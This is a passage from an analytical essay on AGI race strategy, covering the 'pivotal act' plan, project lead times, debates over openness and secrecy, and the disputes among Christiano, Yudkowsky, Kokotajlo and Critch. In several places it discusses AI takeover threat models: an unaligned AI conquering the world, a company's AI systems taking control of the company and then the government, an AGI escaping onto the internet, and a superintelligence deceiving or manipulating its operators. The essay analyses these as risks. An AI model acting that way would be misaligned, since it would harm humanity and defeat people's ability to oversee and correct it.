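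A leak can destroy a lead of any length. Suppose that in month 2 thieves steal the code of the project with the 24-month lead, and that they need one month to get it running. L falls from 24 months to 3, while the project still has to do ten months of alignment work and then carry out the act. If the code leaks at the start to someone who can run it at once, L is practically zero and no positive values of A and E satisfy the inequality. The thieves could also run the AGI without the owner's precautions.

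Leaked ideas are nearly as bad. Yudkowsky guessed that others who had the key ideas and lessons of a project that had been on course to succeed could build a world-destroying AGI with a tenth of the labour and in less time. He wanted security good enough to stop anyone from getting information that would let them recreate the code within about a year. But one commenter observed that researchers can still resign and join a competitor. Another disliked the secrecy itself, because each person who knows about a plan might notice that it is about to go badly wrong.

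The number of rivals matters once the lead has run out, because the world is then safe only as long as every project that has caught up holds back. Yudkowsky made this point about theft by several governments' intelligence agencies. At least one government would probably fail to work through the arguments about alignment correctly, and each would be afraid of the others. As another illustration, suppose that four rivals catch up before the act is complete and that each independently refrains from launching an unsafe AGI with probability 0.8. The probability that all four refrain is

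0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If each rival independently refrains with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all of them refrain is 0.8 with one rival and about 0.11 with ten. For that probability to be 0.8 with four rivals, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 0.95.

Real projects watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all four would hold back or launch for the same reason, such as a treaty or a shared test result, the probability that nobody launches could be as high as 0.8. If no two would ever launch on the same occasion, it drops to 0.2. Having few rivals helps in either case and makes an agreement among them easier to reach.

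In a passage that MIRI's side quoted in the 2022 discussion, Yudkowsky later said he expected that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. By the figures used above, a project could finish in two years but not in three months.

### The dispute over openness

When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015, they wanted to spread AI and its benefits as widely as possible. Musk argued that widespread access was the best defence against misuse because it would keep any small group from having "AI superpower". *Should AI Be Open*, an early reply published by the Future of Life Institute, compares this idea to a world where anyone can build a nuclear weapon without needing materials that are easy to control. To prevent any one country from having a monopoly, that world's elites send building instructions to every household,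 and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins.

As Yudkowsky understood it, Hassabis had been trying to give DeepMind the kind of resource advantage that the plan needed. Yudkowsky complained that Musk then "started an openness fad and an arms race, and probably got us all killed". OpenAI's founding added a well-funded rival and threatened to shorten every lead by making research public.

This probably gives OpenAI too much of the blame for openness. By Bostrom's account, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already regularly presented their latest work at conferences and put it online, sometimes with the code. This openness helped the companies recruit, because researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation, and the most talented young people care about this most. A project that kept its work secret to protect its lead would therefore have had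 more trouble hiring the people it needed to stay ahead. Yudkowsky's charge that OpenAI started an arms race is harder to test, since nobody knows how long DeepMind would have stayed ahead without it.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom 2016, published in a journal in 2017) examined the dispute in detail. Bostrom asked how openness would affect the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

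Openness makes the control problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, projects differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay near the front. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI is fully functional. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. If enough teams are close behind, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

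He also considered safety measures that make an AI less effective, such as making it run a hundred times slower. A project far ahead could accept this for a while and use the time to prevent others from launching faster but less desirable systems. Such a handicap lengthens E in the inequality. If an act took three months and depended only on the AI's speed, a hundredfold slowdown would make it take 25 years, so in practice a project could accept only much smaller handicaps.

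The case for openness is also partly about safety. Outsiders can correct a team's wishful thinking, and Bostrom suspected that this would help safety work more than other AI research. Developers can fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about what it can do, because tests show its capabilities more clearly. Competitors also have less reason to cut corners if they are confident of sharing in the benefits when someone else wins. Lower enmity had the same effect in Bostrom's race model with Armstrong and Shulman.

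In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) found disagreement about openness both within and outside the AI safety community, and considered people justified in fearing that a few would hold the power to create AGI and choose its values. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the future, but he doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same public code may share the same flaw, and even a balance of power between them might not last or protect humans. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them.

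Bostrom judged each kind of openness separately. He thought projects should share their safety techniques, and he generally welcomed openness about their goals and how they are run. Openness about capabilities could help society prepare but might also intensify the race. Whether to share science and source code may depend on how far off AGI is. If it is still far off, whatever a project publishes today will have spread by the time it matters, so the project could publish early and become secretive later. But if a project keeps that option, its early openness isn't a credible promise to share advanced AI.

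### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI was moving away from openness by 2018. Simon Willison compared its mission statements over the years and found that in 2018 it dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. In April of that year it adopted a Charter, which The Next Web covered in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it still published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

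OpenAI also promised in the Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a competition without time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

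Such a promise could supply the lead that the plan needs. Suppose the first project is 12 months ahead of OpenAI and 24 months ahead of a third project. With A at 12 months and E at 3, the first project would fail. If OpenAI stopped competing, L would rise to 24 months and the first project would have time to finish. OpenAI's staff might also help it shorten A.

But the promise binds only OpenAI, so it does nothing about a third project that is also close behind. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor shared its values and was careful enough. In a close race, it could believe that it would finish first, and then the condition would not apply. Until the condition was met, OpenAI intended to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thought that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If it did assist another project, Yudkowsky's warning about mergers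 would apply, because the combined project would be only as secret and secure as its weaker half.

Quarrels could also create more competitors. By OpenAI's account, Musk proposed in early February 2018 to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and considered this the only path with any hope of rivalling Google. When he left later that month, he planned to build a competing AGI inside Tesla. But his departure removed one of Yudkowsky's objections to OpenAI, that Musk might sway its board towards releasing a superhuman AI to everyone.

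The 2017 plan depended on a leader with few close competitors, but OpenAI has since put more weight on competition. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) listed five principles without repeating the promise to stop and assist. He did expect that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) listed preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of commercial competition.

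### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

In November 2018, Soares announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety.

One reason was that ideas about alignment might also help people build AGI. Soares compared two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds for a result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, though it can't classify a picture on its own. Discoveries like that might help careless projects as much as careful ones. In terms of the inequality, publishing them could shorten A for a careful leader but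 also reduce its lead. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind it would find, because the consequences of an idea may take five or ten years to appear.

Soares admitted that this argument is weaker if AGI is close. If existing methods were nearly enough to build it, MIRI's theories would hardly have time to speed anyone up. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

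Soares's other reasons had less to do with rivals. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided certain thoughts because they might later have to worry about publishing them. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Soares also believed that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's work considerably, but his evidence was the researchers' own reports.

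He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess people, get advice from other scientists, and raise money from donors who could no longer see what they were paying for. People elsewhere working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, still saw some value in the experiment. He told Axios, for *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), that it would at least produce data about what happens when an AI research organisation takes such a step.

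The policy gave MIRI the secrecy its plan required, but a different project needed the lead. Soares expected MIRI to share its ideas once they were much clearer, or earlier if asked by a project that was committed to the common good, had an adequate security mindset and was strongly interested in this kind of research.

MIRI was also slow to explain the plan. In December 2017 it promised to say more about the conditions in step 7a. Bensinger later said that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. He briefly explained what "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good" meant, but MIRI did not release Yudkowsky's fuller account of the conditions until 2022.

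## 2018 to 2021: can a lead last if progress is gradual?

In the inequality A + E < L, the first project's lead, L, is a fixed number of months, but a real lead can grow or shrink during the A months of alignment work and the E months of the act. This hardly matters if takeoff lasts days, but if it lasts years, a lead that looked long enough at the start may be gone before the project is ready to act.

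### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, who then worked at OpenAI, took Hanson's side in a February 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Annual growth would therefore rise from roughly 3 per cent to 19 per cent, and only later to 100 per cent, which is slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's takeoff.

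Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat, after Yudkowsky commented on it passage by passage. Christiano argued that before people build an incredibly intelligent AI, they will probably build a slightly worse one. He expected this AI to produce growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The first AGI would then appear in a world that weaker systems had already changed, and the leader's rivals would own some of those systems.

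He supported this with an argument about money. If a project can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised $5 billion six months earlier to train one that could only transform it, and then collected six months of enormous profits. Likewise, a rival could have spent less, earlier, on a smaller military advantage and used it to seize the leader's assets.

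Christiano also thought that heavy investment makes it hard to get far ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo had greatly outplayed earlier Go programs, which he attributed to a large laboratory entering a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time AGI was near, leaving few easy gains for one of them to find alone. He allowed that somebody could still pull ahead even with hundreds of billions invested.

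Self-improvement did not change his mind, because he expected it to be gradual too. AI might first double the speed of all AI research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. If some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started with that earlier system.

History gives this view some support. The research group AI Impacts concluded in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that large jumps in an existing line of progress appear to be rare. But it treated the first appearance of a new kind of technology separately, since every measure of progress has to rise from zero at some point. Whether the historical record applies to AGI therefore depends partly on whether AGI is a better version of existing AI or something new.

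If Christiano was right, no project would ever have a power that all the others lacked. As Astral Codex Ten put it, there would be many opportunities to affect the outcome but "no real locus of control". A few large actors, such as the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the biggest companies, might be partial exceptions. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he described how people might hand over decisions to AI systems step by step. If an AI recommends a particle accelerator design for reasons humans can't understand, people can either approve the design or give up much of what the AI could do. A careful project that refuses such designs would lose ground to any close rival that approves them.

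Christiano was not certain of any of this. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that a small difference in technology can make a huge difference in effect. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a chain reaction with a factor of 0.999 has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000 times larger. He thought self-improving AI might have a similar threshold. He also pointed out that no cryptocurrency had appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

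Yudkowsky's main example, as in 2008, was the small biological step from other apes to humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. He argued that AI companies constantly select for usefulness, so they would already have made any small change that brought such a large gain.

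Yudkowsky also doubted that the slightly worse AI would make its owners rich, because governments can take years to approve a vaccine or a self-driving car, and the world might end before approval came. On military use, he thought Christiano was assuming that every project could align the most powerful AI it could build. In his view, sensible developers of a dangerous AI would avoid transforming the world until they could also stop others from destroying it.

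This last point is also a problem for the pivotal act. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if a project needed much more than six months to get from transforming the world to protecting it, or if others had the same technology, somebody else would build the AI that kills everyone. A sudden jump in capability therefore helps only if the project can act before others make the same jump.

The two also discussed Nvidia's existing lead in GPUs, which Christiano estimated allowed it to charge ten times what they cost. Yudkowsky asked how such a lead could last in a competitive market. Christiano answered that the market had been too small to attract strong competitors, and he predicted that the markup would shrink as AI grew. But he had made the same bet the year before and lost, because his semiconductor shares rose by 50 per cent while Nvidia's rose by 70.

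Christiano and Yudkowsky could not find a good way to test their larger disagreement in advance. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted strange events at the end but hardly any beforehand. Yudkowsky thought the lack of early signs was part of what made the danger hard to see.

### Kokotajlo's argument that a short lead could be enough

Others took Christiano's view further and concluded that gradual progress rules out a decisive strategic advantage for any one project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain such an advantage.

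He worried that an unaligned AI in the leading project might use this ability to conquer the world. He did not expect a group of people to do so. A project that had aligned its AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects, which would be a pivotal act in the usual sense.

Kokotajlo began with military history. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the whole world of 1910 on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with that advantage wins about 90 per cent of the time. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and small countries with better technology had repeatedly defeated large empires. He concluded from such cases that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era.

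The same 30 years of progress takes three years if progress is 10 times faster, and less than four months if it is 100 times faster. A lead of four months to three years might therefore be decisive, and he thought leads of this length were fairly common among technology projects.

Readers questioned the military comparison. One argued that if Germany's 1939 army had fought in 1910, it would soon have run out of fuel and steel, because the industry of the time could not have supplied it. The same reader noted that the United States had at least a 30-year technological advantage in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Another pointed out that the comparison is between whole countries, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would have to double in size about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés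 had conquered Mexico with a far smaller share of the region's wealth and soldiers than this objection would suggest he needed.

People often told Kokotajlo that a project could keep its lead for several years only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas at its own rate and either publishes or hoards them. Twenty rivals may together discover far more than the leader, but each can use only the public ideas and its own private ones. The project with the largest private hoard therefore has the most ideas. If it is also slightly more productive than each rival, the gap in ideas keeps growing.

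Hoarding ideas works only if they stay secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, because people would still work in human organisations and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still got the atomic bomb four years after the United States. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought an entire economy leaks far more than a single project.

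He also thought the leader could survive for about five years without selling its best ideas. DeepMind's parent company was then covering its losses of around a billion dollars a year. Christiano objected that a project refusing to trade would run short of money and fall behind rivals that bought one another's private technology. Hanson had made a similar objection in 2008. Wei Dai suggested that the leader could sell access to its AI while keeping the methods secret, as Google does with its search engine. This would bring in money, but rivals could still learn what was possible.

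Kokotajlo also answered the objection that the other projects would unite against the leader. He thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as one project with a decisive advantage. That outcome would fit the prediction but wouldn't help the pivotal-act plan much, since the members would have to agree on who commands the AGI and how to keep it secret.

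In his example, the leading companies stop publishing and one starts a year ahead. Leaks and sales cut its lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months could still be decisive. He compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. By his own 30-year standard, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

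### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

While preparing an improved version, Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he believed none of his critics had noticed. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (the letters stand for decisive strategic advantage), explained that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. The two are related as follows:

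lead in years = ideas the leader is ahead / ideas the rival gains per year

Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 50 ideas a year, it needs two years to reach the leader's present position. If progress becomes ten times faster and the rival gains 500 ideas a year, it needs only 2.4 months. The leader's lead in time has shrunk by 90%, even though nobody stole its ideas and it did not slow down.

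The same numbers show what went wrong in 2019. At 50 ideas a year, a three-year lead is 150 ideas and a 30-year lead is 1,500. When progress is ten times faster, a three-year lead is also 1,500 ideas, so it may indeed be decisive. But a project that is three years ahead today is only 150 ideas ahead, and it would have to increase that lead tenfold during takeoff to stay three years ahead.

The leader's hoard does grow enough to keep its lead in time constant if every project keeps all its ideas secret and discovers new ones in proportion to those it already has. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. If ideas double every year, a leader with 200 is one year ahead of a rival with 100. Three years later they have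 1,600 and 800, so the gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the lead is still one year.

Real projects also use ideas that everyone shares. Kokotajlo considered a leader that makes 10 per cent of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. It is as if a strong wind blew equally on two cars and supplied 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration. The gap in distance between the cars grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks a lot.

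Suppose that after progress speeds up, both projects gain 450 public ideas a year, and the leader adds 60 of its own while the rival adds 50. A leader that starts 100 ideas ahead is 110 ahead after a year, but the rival now gains 500 ideas a year, so that lead amounts to only about 2.6 months. Before progress sped up, a lead of 100 ideas amounted to two years.

Other factors could lengthen the lead again. A leading company might attract more talent and investment, collect more data from its users, or lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. Kokotajlo now thought these advantages would have to be very strong to do this. A project that makes only a small part of the general progress would find keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

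### How much of the argument survived

One commenter thought the mistake changed only the length of the lead and left the main claim intact. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage, but he said his reasoning now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, that the more widely progress is spread among projects, the less likely any of them is to gain such an advantage. He stood by his claims that the necessary lead shrinks as progress accelerates and that leads of several months to three years are fairly common.

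Christiano had meanwhile conceded that a major world power might get ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less time if progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using advanced technology to take over the American government through lobbying and activism, probably after the company's own AI systems had taken control of the company.

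Another commenter suggested that spying and leaking depend on social habits, which may change more slowly than technology. A project that can keep its ideas secret for a year will have many more secrets if each year brings ten times as many ideas. Kokotajlo thought this probably made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but he didn't know whether it could outweigh the automatic loss of time.

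The most difficult question came from a commenter who asked whether dominating others depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. A weapon that rivals cannot counter may be just as useful with a two-month lead as with a two-year lead, provided its owner can use it within two months. Kokotajlo admitted that his model was "a bit janky" and that a better one might use ideas. He suggested checking whether the number of years' lead needed for dominance had historically fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year, but he had no data to settle the question.

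Whether a lead is long enough for a pivotal act depends on how much of the project's work speeds up with general progress. The earlier project needed 12 months for alignment (A) and 3 months for the act (E), and had a lead of 24 months. If general progress becomes ten times faster before it starts and its hoard of ideas stays the same, its lead falls to 2.4 months. If alignment and the act also become ten times faster, they take 1.5 months together and the project still succeeds. If only alignment speeds up, the total is 4.2 months and the project fails. If neither speeds up, the total is still 15 months and the project also fails.

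The act could easily be the slower part. An AI may be able to design a device in a day, but building factories, moving equipment or persuading governments takes longer. Alignment work may also be hard to speed up if people have to check it themselves. The project can't avoid the problem by acting before progress speeds up, because an AI capable of the act could probably also speed up research. Rival projects with similar systems would be speeding up their research too, so the project's lead in time would shrink just when it needed that time.

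A project could avoid this by making much more of the progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the leader starts 100 ideas ahead of its closest rival. Each year it discovers 150 ideas, the rival discovers 50, and both gain another 350 that are public. The lead is worth three months at first, six months after a year and nine months after two. That is still less than the 15 months in the example if A and E do not shrink, and the lead grows only because the project makes three times as many discoveries as its rival and keeps them secret.

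## 2021 and 2022: proponents find no suitable leader, and critics reject acting alone

By September 2021, Yudkowsky no longer thought that a lead of one or two years would save the plan. He expected alignment to take longer than that, and he knew of no project with the secrecy and staff to attempt it. He explained why in an online chat with invited guests, and MIRI published an edited transcript. In 2022, critics objected that a developer that intends to shut down its rivals makes the race more dangerous long before it has an AGI capable of doing so.

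### Who would catch up, and when

Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to build AGI first if it arrived in a world much like that of 2021. He thought another developer would follow about a year later, unless China, France or some other state had already stolen DeepMind's code and run it with the limits raised. If the second developer was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had just founded, he could imagine both companies refraining from running their systems at full power. After about two years, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI lab, hobbyists at home, and intelligence agencies stealing copies from one another. He didn't see how the world could survive after that.

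One guest asked why anyone would take the last step in building an AGI, since nobody wants one that kills them. Yudkowsky answered that many developers did not expect their AGI to destroy the world and would build it because they thought it would be exciting or profitable.

In a preface to the transcript, however, Yudkowsky wrote that some leading figures at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had left MIRI in about 2017, had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling. Yudkowsky therefore advised anyone who would rather coordinate to consider joining Demis Hassabis, or whoever else was ahead, without being too picky. He preferred this even if it delayed the end of the world by only a year.

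He had also changed his mind about takeoff, because simple designs had generalised surprisingly well and improved quickly when developers gave them more computing power. An AI might therefore reach or pass human level without first rewriting itself, and stay around that level for a while before becoming superintelligent. He wasn't sure this would help. The first project would have longer to study its AGI, but its rivals would also have longer to build theirs.

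### Why closing late would leave three months

Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up to advance their careers. A researcher with a new result can keep it quiet, demonstrate it, publish the method, release the code, or release the trained model. Each further step saves competitors more work and earns the researcher more prestige.

Yudkowsky thought that a project that published as usual until AGI was close would become secretive too late, because by the time everyone could see that a system would scale to AGI, nearly everything needed to build it would already be public. Another group would need only about three more months to build its own, and others would follow. Even if the first three groups kept their systems below lethal power, he expected the fourth to raise its system's power to that level.

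He didn't explain how he arrived at three months. With a lead that short, the plan would fail the inequality A + E < L however quick the act (E) was, because the lead (L) would be 3 months and alignment alone (A) would take at least 12 by his 2017 estimate. A project that had closed early might have a lead of 24 months with the same staff, computers and ideas.

Yudkowsky thought secrecy was also needed inside the company. If 150 employees knew the key ideas, he expected some to chat about their work over a beer. Others with access to the code might copy it once a crisis was visible. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers withhold results from the rest of the company, and to keep paying and promoting them as if they had published.

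No project offered the conditions he had listed in 2017. He had a few ideas for machine-learning experiments, but he wanted to try them in a large closed project full of trustworthy people, and he didn't think one existed. He would have liked to work with five particular people at Anthropic, but it seemed to him that he couldn't work with them apart from the rest of the company. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation a few months old, had not yet shown that it could build anything comparable to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He still thought OpenAI's original commitment to openness was about the worst possible strategy.

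One guest thought the arrangement was quite feasible, and argued that five trustworthy specialists shouldn't be impossible to find, that money could buy the computing power, and that DeepMind and OpenAI already kept some of their work unpublished. The guest may have been right about the experiments, but a closed team of five would still not have had a two-year lead over everyone else.

### Why he called the main obstacle technical

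A guest asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook was grim for technical or social reasons, and he answered that the difficulties were technical. He thought that even if a handful of projects cooperated perfectly, or a handful of major governments unwilling to start a nuclear war over AGI did, they would have no way to stop somebody else from building an AGI three months or two years later. He thought an aligned AGI could give them a way, but that they could not align one in the time available.

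Another guest restated the argument in terms close to the inequality, saying that the nearest competitor is at most N years behind, where N is less than two, and that going from being able to build an unaligned AGI to having an aligned one takes longer than N years. If so, A alone exceeds L and the project fails before it can begin the act. The project that Yudkowsky described in 2017 might just have succeeded, but he now thought that alignment would need a "miracle", meaning a favourable development that his picture of the world did not allow for. The project would still need its lead, because even a miracle would take time to turn into a working system.

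A guest objected that this was a failure of coordination, because humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had written fiction about a world that halted its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but that Earth would never do this. His label therefore depended on a political judgement that a worldwide halt would not happen. If a halt is possible, the main obstacle is achieving it, and MIRI later turned to campaigning for one.

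He also doubted that delay would help without progress on alignment. One guest suggested spreading public fear of AGI research to slow every project. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone still died at the end. He added that a frightened public might block the one project able to use a miracle, or officials might conclude that their own country had to build AGI first. The guest answered that public opposition had probably slowed human genetic engineering by much more than three months. Yudkowsky saw that case as a warning, because the opposition had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and driven the science into other countries.

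Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, hoped to stop careless developers without any pivotal act. He proposed hardware that runs AI software only after checking a mathematical proof that the software will stay within safe limits, and he hoped governments would eventually require it. Yudkowsky asked what theorem would be proved. A modern AI system consists largely of huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret, and a proof about rounding errors in those numbers would not show what the system is trying to do. Omohundro expected the field to replace such systems fairly soon with ones that people could specify precisely, but the leading models of 2026 are still neural networks.

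### No act both weak and sufficient

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Yudkowsky forecast that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. This forecast explains why he wanted the pivotal act to come early. If each of the five independently has a 0.8 probability of refraining from launching an unsafe AGI, as in the earlier illustration, the probability that all five refrain is about 0.33.

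The first project would also have just one attempt at aligning its AGI, and in a race it would have a deadline too. Yudkowsky thought that either constraint alone would make alignment terribly hard, even if the project had unlimited time for its one attempt or unlimited safe retries before its deadline.

A "pivotal weak act", one that a harmless AI could carry out, would avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky had concluded that none exists. As an example of a harmless system, he imagined GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. In his scenario, public debate might improve, but Facebook's lab would still destroy the world six months later. If somebody stopped that lab, an open-source group might destroy the world within a year.

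A guest in the 2021 chat had made a more ambitious suggestion, that developers could use AI only for well-defined tasks and people would approve each action after they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky objected that people cannot check the outputs that could save the world. He argued that nobody can reliably work out everything that a DNA sequence for a new protein, or a long string of instructions for a molecular factory, will do. If the designer is a superintelligence that might be hostile, he thought even reading its explanations is unsafe, because it might manipulate the reader. The guest then proposed reaching the same designs slowly, with people checking every step and AI speeding up the steps they already knew how to check. Yudkowsky predicted that China would end the world with code stolen from DeepMind long before that worked, and he put the gap at 50 years of ordinary research.

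Yudkowsky chose the destruction of all GPUs as his measure of the power required because he could honestly say that he wasn't proposing it. He believed that every act likely to work was, and would remain, far outside what people would discuss politely. He also had a technical reason not to want this one, since tiny machines searching the whole planet for chips would have to operate in an extremely complicated environment, which would make the AI controlling them needlessly hard to align. The example was useful mainly for testing proposed alignment methods. He asked whether each method could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world, and often it worked only for weaker systems. Developers also couldn't train an AI on thousands of failed attempts at such an act, because people would notice the first one.

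Taken literally, the example falls short of a pivotal act. A reader in a 2022 discussion pointed out that all governments would treat the project as an enemy and rebuild their chip factories. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who defended acting alone, agreed that something would also have to stop new GPUs from being made. He suggested tiny machines that destroy GPUs, are very hard to eradicate and do little else. The reader expected people to design chips that the machines would not recognise. The reader thought the project would have to defeat every army and then govern the world or control those who did. An AGI that could do this safely, the reader argued, would hardly be easier to build than a fully aligned one.

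This is a serious problem for the idea of a minimal aligned AGI. The example with E = 3 months assumes that the act ends. If the project has to keep suppressing new hardware, it must also keep control of its AGI for years.

Yudkowsky supported his claim about weak acts with an argument about power and with the fact that nobody had found a counterexample, but neither proves the claim. The argument about power is strongest if the AI has to overpower the other developers by itself. A weaker AI might instead give evidence or tools to people who already have the power to restrain those developers, such as governments, and his critics hoped for this.

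### Critch's objection to the intention

Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted an AGI developer to shut down all the others by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), he listed what they might mean by this: hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flooding the media with campaigns to have them shut down by law, or threatening to do such things. He argued that planning this would harm a developer even if it never carried out the plan.

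The developer would first have trouble recruiting, because it would need people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would not want to work with such a team. As the team grew, members would know one another less well, and anyone who expressed ordinary outside opinions might look like a potential traitor. If the team obtained a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves, just when the team most needed to be careful.

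Critch also expected other developers to learn of the intention, because employees change jobs. These developers would then see a winner-take-all contest, and they might fear being injured if an attack on their machines went wrong. He predicted that they would become more desperate and take greater risks.

Critch accepted most of the reasoning behind the plan, including that AGI could cause human extinction and that one of the other projects would probably cause it if the first safe AGI left them all running. Proponents wrote that the first group "allows" the others to continue, but Critch preferred to say that the world allows it, so the first group doesn't have to stop the others itself. He thought the group would probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI, and could demonstrate them to influential, neutral outsiders who had not thought them possible. Those outsiders could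 then help to regulate AI.

He accepted that force might sometimes be needed. He wanted humanity to develop ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), in case an AGI escaped onto the internet or a reckless country built one. But he objected to AGI developers planning to build such devices themselves. An AGI that recommended or carried out an attack on other people's property might also be deceiving its operators.

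### Would outsiders act in time?

Wentworth answered Critch with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses or other pathogens more dangerous to study them. Regulators had plenty of ideas for banning it, and researchers had demonstrated frightening results, yet the world had not banned it. Wentworth thought AI would be harder to regulate because its central dangers, unlike a plague, are hard to notice, and because companies expect to make far more money from AI than from dangerous viruses.

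Another participant doubted the comparison because gain-of-function research mainly threatens individuals, while a convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself. Someone replied that COVID-19 had put great strain on states too. The example therefore shows that a frightening demonstration can fail to produce a ban, but it is weaker evidence about demonstrations that make governments fear for themselves.

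One reader told Critch that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader thought that people who wanted a developer to act alone had considered the United Nations but saw no way to make it care. Another reader described a trade-off between technical ability and political power, in which an unlimited amount of either would make the other unnecessary, but any realistic strategy would need some of both. Critch liked this description, which makes acting alone one end of a range and leaves room for a project with a modest AI and some help from governments.

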